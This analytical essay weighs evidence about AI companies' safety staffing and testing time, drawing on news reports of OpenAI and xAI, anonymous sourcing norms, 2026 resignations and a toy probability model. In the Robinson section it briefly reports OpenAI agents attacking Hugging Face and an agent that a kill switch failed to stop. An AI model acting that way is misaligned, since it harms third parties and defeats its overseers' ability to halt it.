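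OpenAI's larger reorganisation came in July 2026. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, as vice president of both research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said this would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. This is reasonable, since staff who work alongside the developers can raise a problem before it becomes hard to fix. But an executive in charge of both research and safety can also move people from one to the other without closing any team, and outsiders would not see the change.

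A month later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up the Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Both accounts could describe the same arrangement. It would be more informative to know how many people worked full-time on these assessments before and after the change, and whether any of them could still delay a launch.

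### xAI's two or three people

In February 2026, the Washington Post published the most specific claim about xAI. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, cites two people who said the company's AI safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, compared with dozens on similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals. The team was responsible for preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons with the company's chatbot, Grok. Musk and xAI did not respond to the newspaper.

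A colleague could hardly miscount two or three people, but others at xAI and its sister company X, the social network, also had safety duties. A few senior leaders at xAI oversaw product safety and model behaviour. X had its own safety teams, which repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images. Adding X's teams would make the safety staff look much larger, but those teams had little control over the product, and two sources said they struggled even to find out whom to contact at xAI.

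Three of the senior leaders announced in December 2025 that they were leaving. Two months later, The Verge quoted two anonymous former employees in *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (Field, 2026). One, who had left early in 2026, said that xAI had let the safety team go and called safety "a dead org". The other said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company". Musk had just posted a new organisation chart with four product areas and no safety team. These reports are consistent with a tiny safety team having disappeared, although the Post and The Verge may have spoken to some of the same people.

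"Zero safety" is an exaggeration if taken literally. The employee who called safety dead also mentioned basic filters for child sexual abuse material. In July 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, denied that the company had done no safety testing. He said it had run "dangerous capability evals" on its model but gave no results (Fortune, 2025). As an outside adviser, Hendrycks might not appear in a staff count. Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who left in February 2026, is also hard to count because he led both research and safety, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). He thanked Musk when he left and did not complain about safety in the remarks Fortune quoted.

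Musk replied on X after the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz posted quotations from The Verge's article. He wrote that "everyone's job is safety" and that safety was not "some fake department with no power to assuage the concerns of outsiders". He said Tesla and SpaceX had no safety teams either, yet made the safest car and the safest rocket. The full reply appears in Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*.

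Musk defended not having a safety department when he could have named a team or given a number, so xAI very likely had no dedicated safety team at that point. By his definition, everyone at the company was safety staff, so a headcount could not test his claim.

Mowshowitz objected that Tesla has an environmental, health and safety team and that SpaceX has teams for flight safety and mission assurance. The Tesla example is weak, since teams with that name usually protect workers rather than drivers. SpaceX is a much better example because its teams work on the safety of the product itself. He also pointed out that security and recruiting are in some sense everyone's job, but companies still employ people to do them.

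According to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), former engineer Devin Kim has since sued xAI in a California court, alleging that it fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was to present safety concerns to its leaders. His allegation concerns priorities and retaliation, so even if he wins, the verdict may not establish how many people worked on safety.

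### Checking a headcount from outside

Author lists on research papers show who worked on a subject, but they appear months after the work, so they still include people who have left. They may also include students and outside collaborators, and they omit staff whose work stays inside the company. Brundage said on leaving OpenAI that it had placed tighter limits on what he could publish, so a shorter author list might reflect stricter publication rules rather than a smaller team.

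Job postings are more current, but the company may never fill the vacancy, or may be replacing someone who left. The word "safety" in a job title can also mislead. After users made sexual images of real people with Grok, xAI advertised for new safety staff. Siddiqui and colleagues quote one posting whose duties included abuse, spam and child safety. Hiring for that job would increase the middle count in the table above but not the narrow one.

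Staff profiles on sites such as LinkedIn cover more people, but many AI researchers call themselves "member of technical staff", which doesn't show whether they work on safety. Glass.ai even counted participants in bug bounties, who are usually outsiders paid to report flaws. Profiles also go out of date when people change teams but keep their title, which often happens after a reorganisation.

Commercial databases disagree on how many people work at OpenAI. Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at OpenAI OpCo?* gives 464 for December 2025, perhaps because it covers only one of the group's legal entities. Unify's *How Many People Work at OpenAI?* (2026) gives 2,659 for April 2026, but the same page lists 5,012 in New York alone. Kolter's figure of 200 safety staff would be 43% of Revelio's total, 7.5% of Unify's and 4.4% of the 4,500 in press reports.

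## Shortened safety tests at OpenAI and how reporters sourced the story

Testing time should be easier to measure than chips or staff, because a test begins and ends on particular dates. In 2024 and 2025, three newspapers and magazines reported that OpenAI had given people too little time to test new models before release. The Washington Post reported one week, Fortune nine days, and the Financial Times less than a week for some testers. All three relied mainly on anonymous sources, and OpenAI responded to all three.

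### A week for GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations and interpret images, on 13 May 2024. Two months later the Washington Post described how the company had tested it, in an article the Sun Journal reprinted. Three people familiar with the matter told the Post that some members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressured to speed through a new testing protocol to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. The protocol came from the Preparedness Framework, and GPT-4o was the first big chance to apply it. One of the three said OpenAI had "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". All three asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation.

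The Post reported that testers had compressed the evaluations into a single week, and a representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, also unnamed, confirmed it. He thought a week was enough to complete the tests but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed". He was defending the company and had no reason to exaggerate the time pressure, so his confirmation is stronger evidence than another complaint would have been.

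His account also weakens the point about the party. He said that in April he had discussed the tight timing with company leaders, including Murati, and they had agreed to launch an earlier, already tested version of GPT-4o if the tests turned up anything alarming. The company could therefore plan a party knowing that it would have something to launch. Although the team was short of time, it apparently had enough money. It rehearsed for the tests and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

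The plan was weakest at its last stage, when the Safety Advisory Group, which advises OpenAI's leaders, had to analyse the test results. The group knew in advance that it would have limited time to do this, and the fallback could help only if someone spotted the problem before launch day.

Lindsey Held, a spokesperson who did give her name, said OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She added that the company had committed to allowing more time in future.

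The Post also quoted two named former employees, which makes the article look better sourced on the shortened tests than it is. Leike's remark about "shiny products" doesn't mention how long any test took. Saunders had described "rushed and not very solid" safety work on a podcast, but he resigned in February 2024, before the week of the tests, so he could speak only about an earlier pattern at OpenAI.

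### Nine days and a disputed risk rating

Fortune returned to GPT-4o that October in *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024). The reporters interviewed current and former employees and other people familiar with the company, but did not say how many. All wanted anonymity because they feared breaking nondisclosure clauses. One source said the safety teams had only nine days for their assessments, worked more than 20 hours a day, and pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches for them, but this time she told them the date could not move. According to Fortune's sources, OpenAI had picked 13 May to get ahead of Google's developer conference the next day.

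Kahn and colleagues wrote that the Wall Street Journal had already reported aspects of this timeline and that multiple sources had confirmed them to Fortune. They didn't say which aspects, so a reader can't tell whether the nine-day figure came from more than one person. Three weeks later Meyer, also in Fortune, credited the figure to "sources familiar with the situation". There may well have been more than one source, but the earlier article doesn't establish that.

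The source who said one week and the source who said nine days could both be right. The launch fell on a Monday, so the nine days before it were one working week with a weekend at each end. My guess is that people worked through both weekends, and only one of the sources counted those days.

The accounts conflict on whether the testers finished. OpenAI's representative told the Post that a week had been enough to complete the tests. Fortune reported that OpenAI had not entirely finished or verified its testing by the launch and had relied on a preliminary assessment that the model was safe. Perhaps the team had run every test but not checked all the results. A log of when each test finished would show which account is more accurate.

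Fortune's source also alleged that the rush had led to a mistake. After the launch, a safety researcher found that GPT-4o seemed to exceed OpenAI's limit for persuasion, the ability to change people's views or get them to do things. OpenAI had rated the risk "medium", but the researcher told colleagues it might be "high", and OpenAI had said it would not release a model with a "high" rating.

OpenAI denied this characterisation, saying it had followed "a deliberate and empirical safety process" and that the higher ratings came from a flaw in the later tests. OpenAI thus concedes that the later tests produced higher ratings, and an outside expert could judge from the test design whether the method was flawed. OpenAI also argued that hundreds of millions of people had since used the model safely. This argument is weaker, because a poorly tested model can still turn out to be harmless.

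The article also reported that many OpenAI staff thought o1, a reasoning model released in September 2024, wasn't ready, and that Altman pushed for a quick release to impress investors. The details came largely from one source, who gave no number of days. OpenAI replied with a statement from two members of the board's safety committee, Kolter and Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency. They said that the release "demonstrated rigorous evaluations and safety mitigations", but they gave no dates either.

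### The Financial Times and "months to days"

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing time again. Its sources included people outside the company, since OpenAI also gives new models to independent groups for testing. Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, but now had days, sometimes less than a week, according to City AM's summary of the story, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. One current tester called this "reckless". The FT also quoted former employees by name, including Kokotajlo, but the testing times came from unnamed sources.

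OpenAI told the FT that automation had made its evaluations quicker. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. In effect, OpenAI agreed that the tests took less time but disputed that they were worse. Automation could well shorten a test that consists of thousands of written questions, but it does less to speed up one in which a biologist has to probe a model by hand and think about the answers.

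The newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the story a week later, and a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework. The framework is a set of rules, so it can't show how long anyone spent on a particular test.

If GPT-4o's main risk tests took about a week in May 2024, most of the drop from "months to days" had happened by then, not suddenly in 2025 as the phrase suggests. The newer report still matters because Held had said that OpenAI would allow more time in future, yet eleven months after the GPT-4o launch some testers apparently had no more than before.

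### Records from outside the newsrooms

OpenAI's own account supports the six-month figure for GPT-4. In April 2023 the company wrote that after training the model, it had spent more than six months making it safer before release. That period included fixing problems as well as looking for them, so testing alone took less time. Comparing it with the few days that some testers had in 2025 exaggerates how much testing time fell, but probably doesn't account for the whole drop.

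OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card, a document describing the model's risks and how the company tested for them, in August 2024, almost three months after the launch. According to the card, from early March to late June outside red teamers tried to make successive versions of the model misbehave so that OpenAI could fix the faults. They looked for illegal sexual content, violence, self-harm, misinformation and bias, among other things. OpenAI also described preparedness tests during training and a final round before launch, but didn't say when the final round took place.

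OpenAI therefore spent more than a week testing GPT-4o, but it ran its final tests for catastrophic risks in about a week. Ten weeks of red teaming before the launch could not make up for a hurried final round, because most of the problems the red teamers looked for, such as bias, are different from the ones the preparedness team was looking for.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has said publicly that it received an early version of GPT-4.5 a week before the model's release in February 2025, and that it evaluated o3, the main model in the FT's story, in a relatively short time. METR puts its name on its reports and depends on companies for early access, so it has some reason not to exaggerate. Its account supports the FT's reporting on outside testers but doesn't show how long OpenAI's own staff had.

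| Model | Time | Whose time it was | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Six months | Testers, in the FT's account; everyone making the model safer, in OpenAI's | The FT's sources and OpenAI |
| GPT-4o | Early March to late June 2024 | Outside red teamers, on successive versions | OpenAI's system card |
| GPT-4o | One week | The preparedness team, in its final tests | The Post and OpenAI's representative |
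| GPT-4o | Nine days | Safety teams | One unnamed source in Fortune |
| GPT-4.5 | One week | METR, with an early version | METR |
| o3 | Less than a week | Some testers | Unnamed sources in the FT |

None of these figures contradicts another. An outside group that gets a model late may have five days with it while the company's own staff have had five weeks. To compare two figures fairly, a reader would need to know which version of the model each tester had, what they were testing for, and whether the testing period was counted up to the launch or until the results were ready.

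### What newsrooms require of an anonymous source

Large news organisations publish rules for using anonymous sources. The Associated Press allows them only when the material is information rather than opinion and is vital to the story, the reporter can't get it on other terms, and the source is reliable and in a position to have direct knowledge. A manager must know who the source is and approve using them. The agency normally wants more than one source, and it tells reporters to explain why the person needs anonymity and, where relevant, the person's motive for talking.

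The Reuters handbook also asks that a source have direct knowledge or represent an authority that does. It warns that sources are less reliable the further they are from the event, and it allows stories with a single unnamed source only as exceptions, with a supervisor's approval. At the New York Times, at least one editor must know the source's identity. The Financial Times follows the Editors' Code, the rulebook of the British press, which requires journalists to protect confidential sources.

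By these standards the Post and Fortune did fairly well. Both explained why their sources wanted anonymity, and both quoted the company at length. Neither discussed what the sources hoped to achieve by talking, and neither cited a document showing how long the tests lasted. A calendar invitation or the message that gave testers access to the model would have been better evidence than anyone's recollection. The "reckless" quotation in the FT's story may not meet the AP's first condition, because it is an opinion. It makes the story more dramatic without adding information about the number of days.

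Reporters often describe such sources as "people familiar with the matter". Readers can infer from this that there was more than one person and that the reporter thought they knew something. They can't tell whether the sources worked at the company or whether their knowledge was first-hand and independent, which is also the problem with the six sources in Section 1. Nor can they tell whether only one person supplied the number and the others confirmed only that the launch was rushed.

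Summaries often change how a story's sources are described. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) attributed the FT's story to eight people "familiar with the matter". ChainCatcher's *British media* (2025) described the eight as familiar with OpenAI's testing process, which sounds more like direct knowledge. The Verge's *OpenAI is plagued by safety concerns* reduced the Post's three people to one, and credited the remark about the party to "an anonymous employee". The Post had called that speaker only "one of the people", which could include someone who had left OpenAI or had never worked there.

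Employees don't necessarily know about their company's safety tests. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that details of safety procedures were "very siloed" even inside the company. "I could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it," they wrote. A reporter could truthfully describe this person as familiar with OpenAI, so it matters whether a source is familiar with the company or with the tests.

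### Reading a company's reply

Right of reply is the practice of putting an allegation to its subject before publication and printing the answer. The AP requires serious efforts to reach anyone a story may show in a bad light, and reasonable time for them to respond. The Editors' Code is looser, requiring a fair opportunity to reply to significant inaccuracies when reasonably called for. Most investigative reporters ask for comment anyway, partly because mistakes they hear about before publication are easy to fix.

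A company's reply is most useful when readers match it to each part of the allegation. OpenAI confirmed the week to the Post and denied cutting corners. It told Fortune that it disagreed with "many of the characterizations" in the article, without specifying which. It did answer the persuasion claim specifically, and it contradicted the claim about Google by saying that its own safety and readiness processes determined its release dates. None of its published answers replaced the nine days with another number, although a company that knew the figure was badly wrong could easily have corrected it and looked better as a result.

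A company's silence on a number is still weaker evidence than confirmation, because a spokesperson may not have the dates to hand or may not want to set a precedent by disclosing them. Readers can reasonably treat the week as established, the nine days as probable, and the adequacy of the tests as still in dispute, because OpenAI has published too little for outsiders to settle it.

### How the New Yorker handled attribution and denials

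Magazine investigations have more room to show their sourcing than news reports do. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz worked for about a year and a half on the New Yorker's April 2026 article about Altman, the source of Section 2's figure of 1–2% for the Superalignment team's compute. They discussed the work in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, and Farrow discussed it again in The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*. David Remnick, the New Yorker's editor, conducted the WNYC interview, so it did little to test their reporting.

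The two reporters spoke to more than 100 people, and to Altman more than a dozen times. They also had memos by Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the New Yorker article, which describes the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". The memos were written at the time, but both men had fallen out with Altman, and Marantz said the memos contained no single piece of decisive proof.

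More than 100 people contributed to the article, but only four of them supplied the compute figure, so the number of interviews is a poor guide to how well any one claim is supported. Farrow said that sources who were wary of being quoted at first became much more willing to go on the record. This may mean that criticising Altman had become safer, in which case the later speakers took less risk than the first ones.

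Farrow gave an example of how he weighed a denial. After Altman's dismissal and return in 2023, the law firm WilmerHale investigated and reported its findings only orally. Altman told the reporters he believed that everyone who joined the board afterwards had received the briefing. A person with direct knowledge called this a lie. Farrow concluded that Altman's statement appeared to be untrue, but allowed that he might have been misinformed. The claim and the denial concern the same fact, and Farrow describes how the source knew it. He also distinguishes a false statement from a deliberately false one.

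Farrow said he left some material out of the article because Altman had made a good argument against it, or because it might be sensational even if true. Readers of a published investigation therefore mostly see the denials that failed to change the reporter's mind. If those denials look weak, that may be because the allegations with good answers were left out.

The reporters also spent months investigating lurid claims about Altman's private life. Prominent executives had repeated some of these claims to Farrow as common knowledge, and Altman's rivals were circulating dossiers about the claims. Farrow found no corroboration, and the article reported that. Counting the people who believed the claims would have given the wrong answer, because few if any of them had a way of knowing whether the claims were true.

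### Whether the outlets quoted the same people

Defenders of OpenAI could object that all these stories come from a handful of unhappy staff who talk to every reporter. For the two accounts of GPT-4o, this is quite likely to be partly true, because overlap is hard to avoid when few people dare to speak. As an invented example, suppose 20 people knew the test schedule at first hand, and the Post spoke to three of them and Fortune to two. If all 20 were equally willing to talk, the chance that at least one spoke to both would be 28%. If only six were willing, it would be 80%.

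Reporters also reuse contacts and repeat claims from earlier articles. Kahn wrote Fortune's story about the missing compute and co-wrote the one about the nine days, so some of the same people may have helped with both. Goldman reported Kokotajlo's estimate of departures in August, then repeated it without his name five weeks later in the article she wrote with Kahn and Hays. A reader of both articles could easily mistake the repeated estimate for a second confirmation.

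The overlap can't be complete, however, because at least five of the FT's eight sources were not among the Post's three. Those who described the tests of o3 were also talking about events almost a year after GPT-4o's launch, which nobody could have learned of from the earlier quarrel. The reports that followed the FT's story added no witnesses. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) and the summaries by City AM, Investing.com and ChainCatcher all rely on the same eight people.

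The objection is weakest against the best-supported figure, the one week that GPT-4o's tests took. OpenAI's representative confirmed that figure, so it would hold even if one disgruntled employee had made every anonymous complaint about the model.

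## Public resignations from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

The sources for the stories about OpenAI's tests were anonymous, but people who resign publicly can be identified. Four such resignations drew wide coverage in 2026. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic and Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in February, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, and David Robinson left OpenAI in October. All four sounded alarmed, but in the passages that the press quoted, none of them gave a figure for safety staff, compute, money or testing days. Only one quoted remark, by Robinson, came close to a claim about safety resources.

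### Sharma and Hitzig

Sharma joined Anthropic in August 2023 and left on 9 February 2026, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*. He had led the Safeguards Research Team since the company formed it in early 2025. According to Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, Sharma had studied why models flatter their users, developed defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and written one of the first AI safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Some headlines overstated his role, such as PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost*, which implied that he was responsible for safety at the whole company. He would have known what his own team had asked for and received, but not necessarily what the other safety teams had.

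His letter hardly draws on that knowledge. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", but Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* noted that he didn't specify why he was leaving. Even his most quoted phrase, "the world is in peril", referred to a series of connected crises, not just AI. The letter praised Anthropic at some length and made no specific charge that the company could have answered. Sharma gave up a senior job and said he planned to study poetry. He had worked at Anthropic for two and a half years, so he probably kept some vested equity.

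Hitzig, an economist, resigned on the same Monday as Sharma, for unrelated reasons. She had spent two years at OpenAI helping to shape how it built and priced its models, and she also held a junior fellowship at Harvard (Edwards, 2026, *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path*). OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on the day she left. Two days later she argued in the New York Times that the company was repeating Facebook's mistakes.

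She worried that OpenAI would come under growing pressure to exploit what people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, though she didn't object to advertising as such. OpenAI said that it would label the ads and that they would not influence the chatbot's answers. She doubted that this would last because, she said, the company was "building an economic engine" with incentives to break its own rules (Tech Brew, 2026). Gizmodo's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented ‘Archive of Human Candor’ Is Dangerous* found her warning more concrete than Sharma's. It is more concrete, because outsiders can watch whether OpenAI keeps its promises about ads. But even if she is right about the ads, that would not show that OpenAI's safety teams are understaffed.

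### Coxon

Coxon announced his resignation on X on 8 September, and his post had more than 115 million views by the next day. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from huge amounts of data. His job was to make models more capable rather than test or safeguard them. He could see how fast his colleagues worked and hear what they feared, but he had no obvious way of knowing what resources the safety teams received.

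He is the only one of the four whose financial sacrifice is fairly clear. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested. He still had equity in OpenAI, which may have given him a motive to hurt its competitor, but he was at least as hard on OpenAI. He wrote that its staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that Anthropic's understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". He also said he was leaving the industry, so he had no new employer in it to please.

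His post accused both companies of acting irresponsibly and "gambling with our lives". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out that he had not called their safety work fake. He thought it was inadequate given the competitive pressure on it. In the Axios interview, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what would happen later: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

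That is the closest Coxon came to describing how Anthropic treats safety work, and it favours the company. It also weakens his own case, so he probably meant it. It is still weak evidence, because he had been there for four months and worked on something else. Axios nevertheless called him a whistleblower in its headline, a word that usually means someone who has exposed hidden wrongdoing.

The best-known replies came from two colleagues rather than a company spokesperson. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct about what people there believed, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Coxon's phrase, "by the end of the decade", covers a shorter period. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, agreed that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. He said he was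 speaking only for himself, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026).

Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) presented this as three researchers going public. Two of them were responding to the first, but each knows his own beliefs, so they still support Coxon's claim about what people in the industry think. They add little about resources. Hubinger said that Anthropic was trying its best but didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. That could be because too few people were working on one, or because the problem is very hard.

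### Robinson

Robinson was much better placed to know about resources. In three and a half years at OpenAI, he had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. News outlets disagreed about his title. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* said he led the Safety Systems team from 2024, but also listed Johannes Heidecke as its head. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* called him a Safety Transparency Lead, which fits his own account that he led the writing of the safety reports. Someone in that job would probably know when test results arrived and whether the testers had asked for more time.

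Robinson's essay in The Atlantic mainly criticised OpenAI's culture. He thought the company was "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed" because it released models and fixed problems as they appeared. He told NPR that this approach had worked for chatbots but not for AI agents that act in the world (WBOI, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026). He wanted redundancy like that of commercial aviation, where a tired mechanic can tick the wrong box without causing a disaster.

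Redundancy costs money and staff time, so Robinson's argument implies that OpenAI should spend more on safety, but it doesn't establish what OpenAI spends now. He also cited the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and a "kill switch" that later failed to stop an agent. These incidents show that safeguards failed, which can happen whether a safety team is well funded or underfunded.

The only borderline claim about resources is Robinson's, and it concerns time. He considered staying to fight for changes to staffing and culture, but he and his colleagues were so busy with current models that they had very little time for anything larger. An investigator could check this against hiring requests, project assignments and the launch calendar. If Robinson worked on safety reports for his whole time at OpenAI, the 12 launches averaged one every three and a half months. But in this account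 he doesn't say that managers refused to provide more people, and safety staff can be overworked even at a company that funds them generously. The exact wording is also weak evidence, because it comes from Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*, a Romanian article based on Business Insider's account of the essay.

OpenAI answered that it was keeping its models from becoming more capable than it could "safely manage and secure", and that it paused training or held models back when it needed to slow down. It also said it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. OpenAI had in fact paused some training that summer. This shows that the company will sometimes accept a delay, but Robinson's complaint was about how careful it is when working at full speed. Robinson himself had written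 in September that things at OpenAI were "changing significantly by the day", though he didn't know whether they were changing fast enough.

### Sorting the statements

| Speaker | Statement | Kind of claim | What could test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma | It is hard to let values govern actions | Culture | No obvious record |
| Hitzig | Advertising will push OpenAI to break its own rules | Prediction about incentives | OpenAI's later handling of ads |
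| Coxon | People building AI believe it could kill everyone | Staff beliefs | An anonymous survey of staff |
| Coxon | Neither company acts responsibly | Judgement | Depends on the standard |
| Coxon | He has not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast rivals | His own observation | Accounts from its safety teams |
| Robinson | OpenAI takes less care than it needs to | Judgement on culture and risk | Depends on the standard |
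| Robinson | Safety staff had little time for larger changes | Borderline resource claim | Hiring requests, assignments and launch dates |

The four resignations therefore include no clear claims about resources and one borderline claim. A quieter departure produced a claim that is easier to check than any of these, because a staff list could quickly confirm or refute it. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit*, the Financial Times reported that Chloé Bakalar, who left as OpenAI's head of ethics after less than a year, had been the company's only dedicated ethicist.

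### A toy model of 100 safety staff

Whatever the letters say, the number of resignations could itself be evidence that safety work is under-resourced. How strong that evidence is depends on how many employees would publicly criticize a company even if its safety teams had what they needed. The following model illustrates this with invented numbers.

Imagine a company with 100 safety staff. If it starves their work, 60 of them are dissatisfied. If it doesn't, 10 are, because some people dislike any employer. In both cases a fifth of the dissatisfied leave, and a quarter of those leavers criticise the company in public. The expected number of critics is:

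starved: 60 × 1/5 × 1/4 = 3

not starved: 10 × 1/5 × 1/4 = 0.5

The actual number will vary by chance. If people decide independently, a Poisson distribution describes the variation well. For an expected number *m*, it gives these probabilities:

at least one critic: 1 − e^(−m)

at least three critics: 1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2)

The chance of at least one critic appearing is 95% if the company starves safety and 39% if it doesn't. That is a likelihood ratio of about 2.4, which makes it modest evidence. The chance of at least three appearing is 58% if the company starves safety and 1.4% if it doesn't, a ratio of about 40. A reader who initially saw a 25% chance that the company starves safety would raise it to 45% after learning of at least one critic, or to 93% after learning of at least three.

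The second result depends heavily on critics acting independently, and people who work on AI safety often know each other. Robinson wrote that he was joining "a parade of former colleagues" and that he agreed with others who had recently left. If friends always leave and speak in groups of three, keeping the expected number of critics the same means that the starved company produces one group on average and the other company a sixth of a group. The chance of at least three critics is then the chance of at least one group, which is 63% at the starved company and 15% at the other. The ratio falls from 40 to about 4.

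Shared beliefs have a similar effect. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* quotes Sam Altman as explaining the departures of safety researchers by saying that "my vibes don't really fit" with much of traditional AI safety. If he is right, some people would leave OpenAI regardless of their budget, although a chief executive with little sympathy for a field may also give it less money. Suppose that 20 more of the 100 staff object to building such powerful AI at all, and leave and speak at the same rates as the dissatisfied. They add one expected critic in each case, bringing the totals to 4 and 1.5.

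| Assumption | At least three critics if starved | At least three if not starved | Likelihood ratio | A 25% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone decides independently | 58% | 1.4% | 40 | 93% |
| Friends leave and speak in threes | 63% | 15% | 4.1 | 58% |
| 20 more staff object to the whole project | 76% | 19% | 4.0 | 57% |
| Both | 74% | 39% | 1.9 | 38% |

With both assumptions, three critics are weaker evidence than one critic was in the original model. People have publicly raised a cruder version of the same suspicion, accusing some of those who resigned of joining a coordinated campaign to make the public distrust AI. Those accused denied it. Robinson disclosed that he had hired a public relations firm to handle the attention, but said that the decision to speak was entirely his own. Their statements could be true even if some of them had coordinated.

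The four resignations came from two companies, and Coxon wasn't on a safety team at either, so they don't amount to three critics from one safety staff. In the model's terms, Anthropic had one critic in 2026, Sharma, if his letter counts as criticism of the company. OpenAI had Robinson and perhaps Hitzig, whose work included safety policy. It also had about 200 safety staff, by its board member Zico Kolter's count. Doubling the staff in the model doubles the expected critics, to 6 at a company that treats safety badly and 1 at a company that treats it well. The ratio for at least one critic then drops from 2.4 to 1.6, because a large enough company will usually have a public critic however it treats safety.

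The content of the letters matters too. If critics from starved teams mention a shortage of resources half the time, and critics from well-supplied teams do so a tenth of the time, a letter without that complaint has a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Multiplying this by 2.4 gives 1.3, so a resignation that doesn't mention resources should barely change anyone's opinion about whether the team was starved.

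### People the count leaves out

Counting public critics can also make a company look better than it is. In the model, 48 of the 60 dissatisfied staff at the starved company never leave. Hubinger and Marks agreed with much of what Coxon said but stayed at Anthropic, which shows that critics who stay can be senior and candid. Nolan notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it wasn't in the company's interest for its alignment science lead to announce that it had no plan for aligning superintelligence. This makes the lead's statement more credible than the same words from someone with a grudge.

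An anonymous survey of the remaining safety staff would be far more informative than waiting for resignations. If only dissatisfied people left, 48 of the 88 safety staff still at the starved company (55%) would be dissatisfied, compared with 8 of 98 (8%) at the other company. Even a small random sample would usually be enough to distinguish the two.

Criticism from people who leave for a competitor is harder to interpret. They may talk down their old employer because they now hold shares in its rival. Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded, is an obvious destination for OpenAI's critics, and the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman moved there in August 2024. But people who join a rival may also keep quiet because their new employer doesn't want a public quarrel. If half of the dissatisfied leavers in the model joined rivals and never spoke, the expected number of critics from the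 company that starves its safety work would fall from 3 to 1.5, and the chance of there being none would rise from 5% to 22%. The financial motive to criticize a former employer doesn't seem to apply to the 2026 resignations. Sharma turned to poetry, Coxon left the industry, Hitzig had her fellowship and Robinson said he wanted to put pressure on the companies from outside.

Satisfied people also leave, but few of them write essays about it. If a tenth of the satisfied staff in the model leave each year, the company that starves its safety work loses 16 people, 12 of them dissatisfied, and the other company loses 11, 2 of them dissatisfied. The totals are fairly close, so a long list of departures is weak evidence by itself. Mint's list of ten prominent people who left OpenAI in 2026 includes its chief operating officer, chief revenue officer and chief marketing officer, who did not work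 in safety research.

Calvin French-Owen, the engineer who wrote favourably about OpenAI after leaving, also gave a reason to doubt how much any former employee can know about it. In *Reflections on OpenAI*, he called it "a very secretive place" and wrote that he regularly read news about the company in the press before hearing it at work.

If no critic speaks, the silence favours by 12 to 1 the conclusion that the company is not starving its safety work, under the original model's assumption that a quarter of dissatisfied employees who leave feel free to talk. If fear or a contract reduced that share to one in 40, the ratio would fall to 1.3 to 1.

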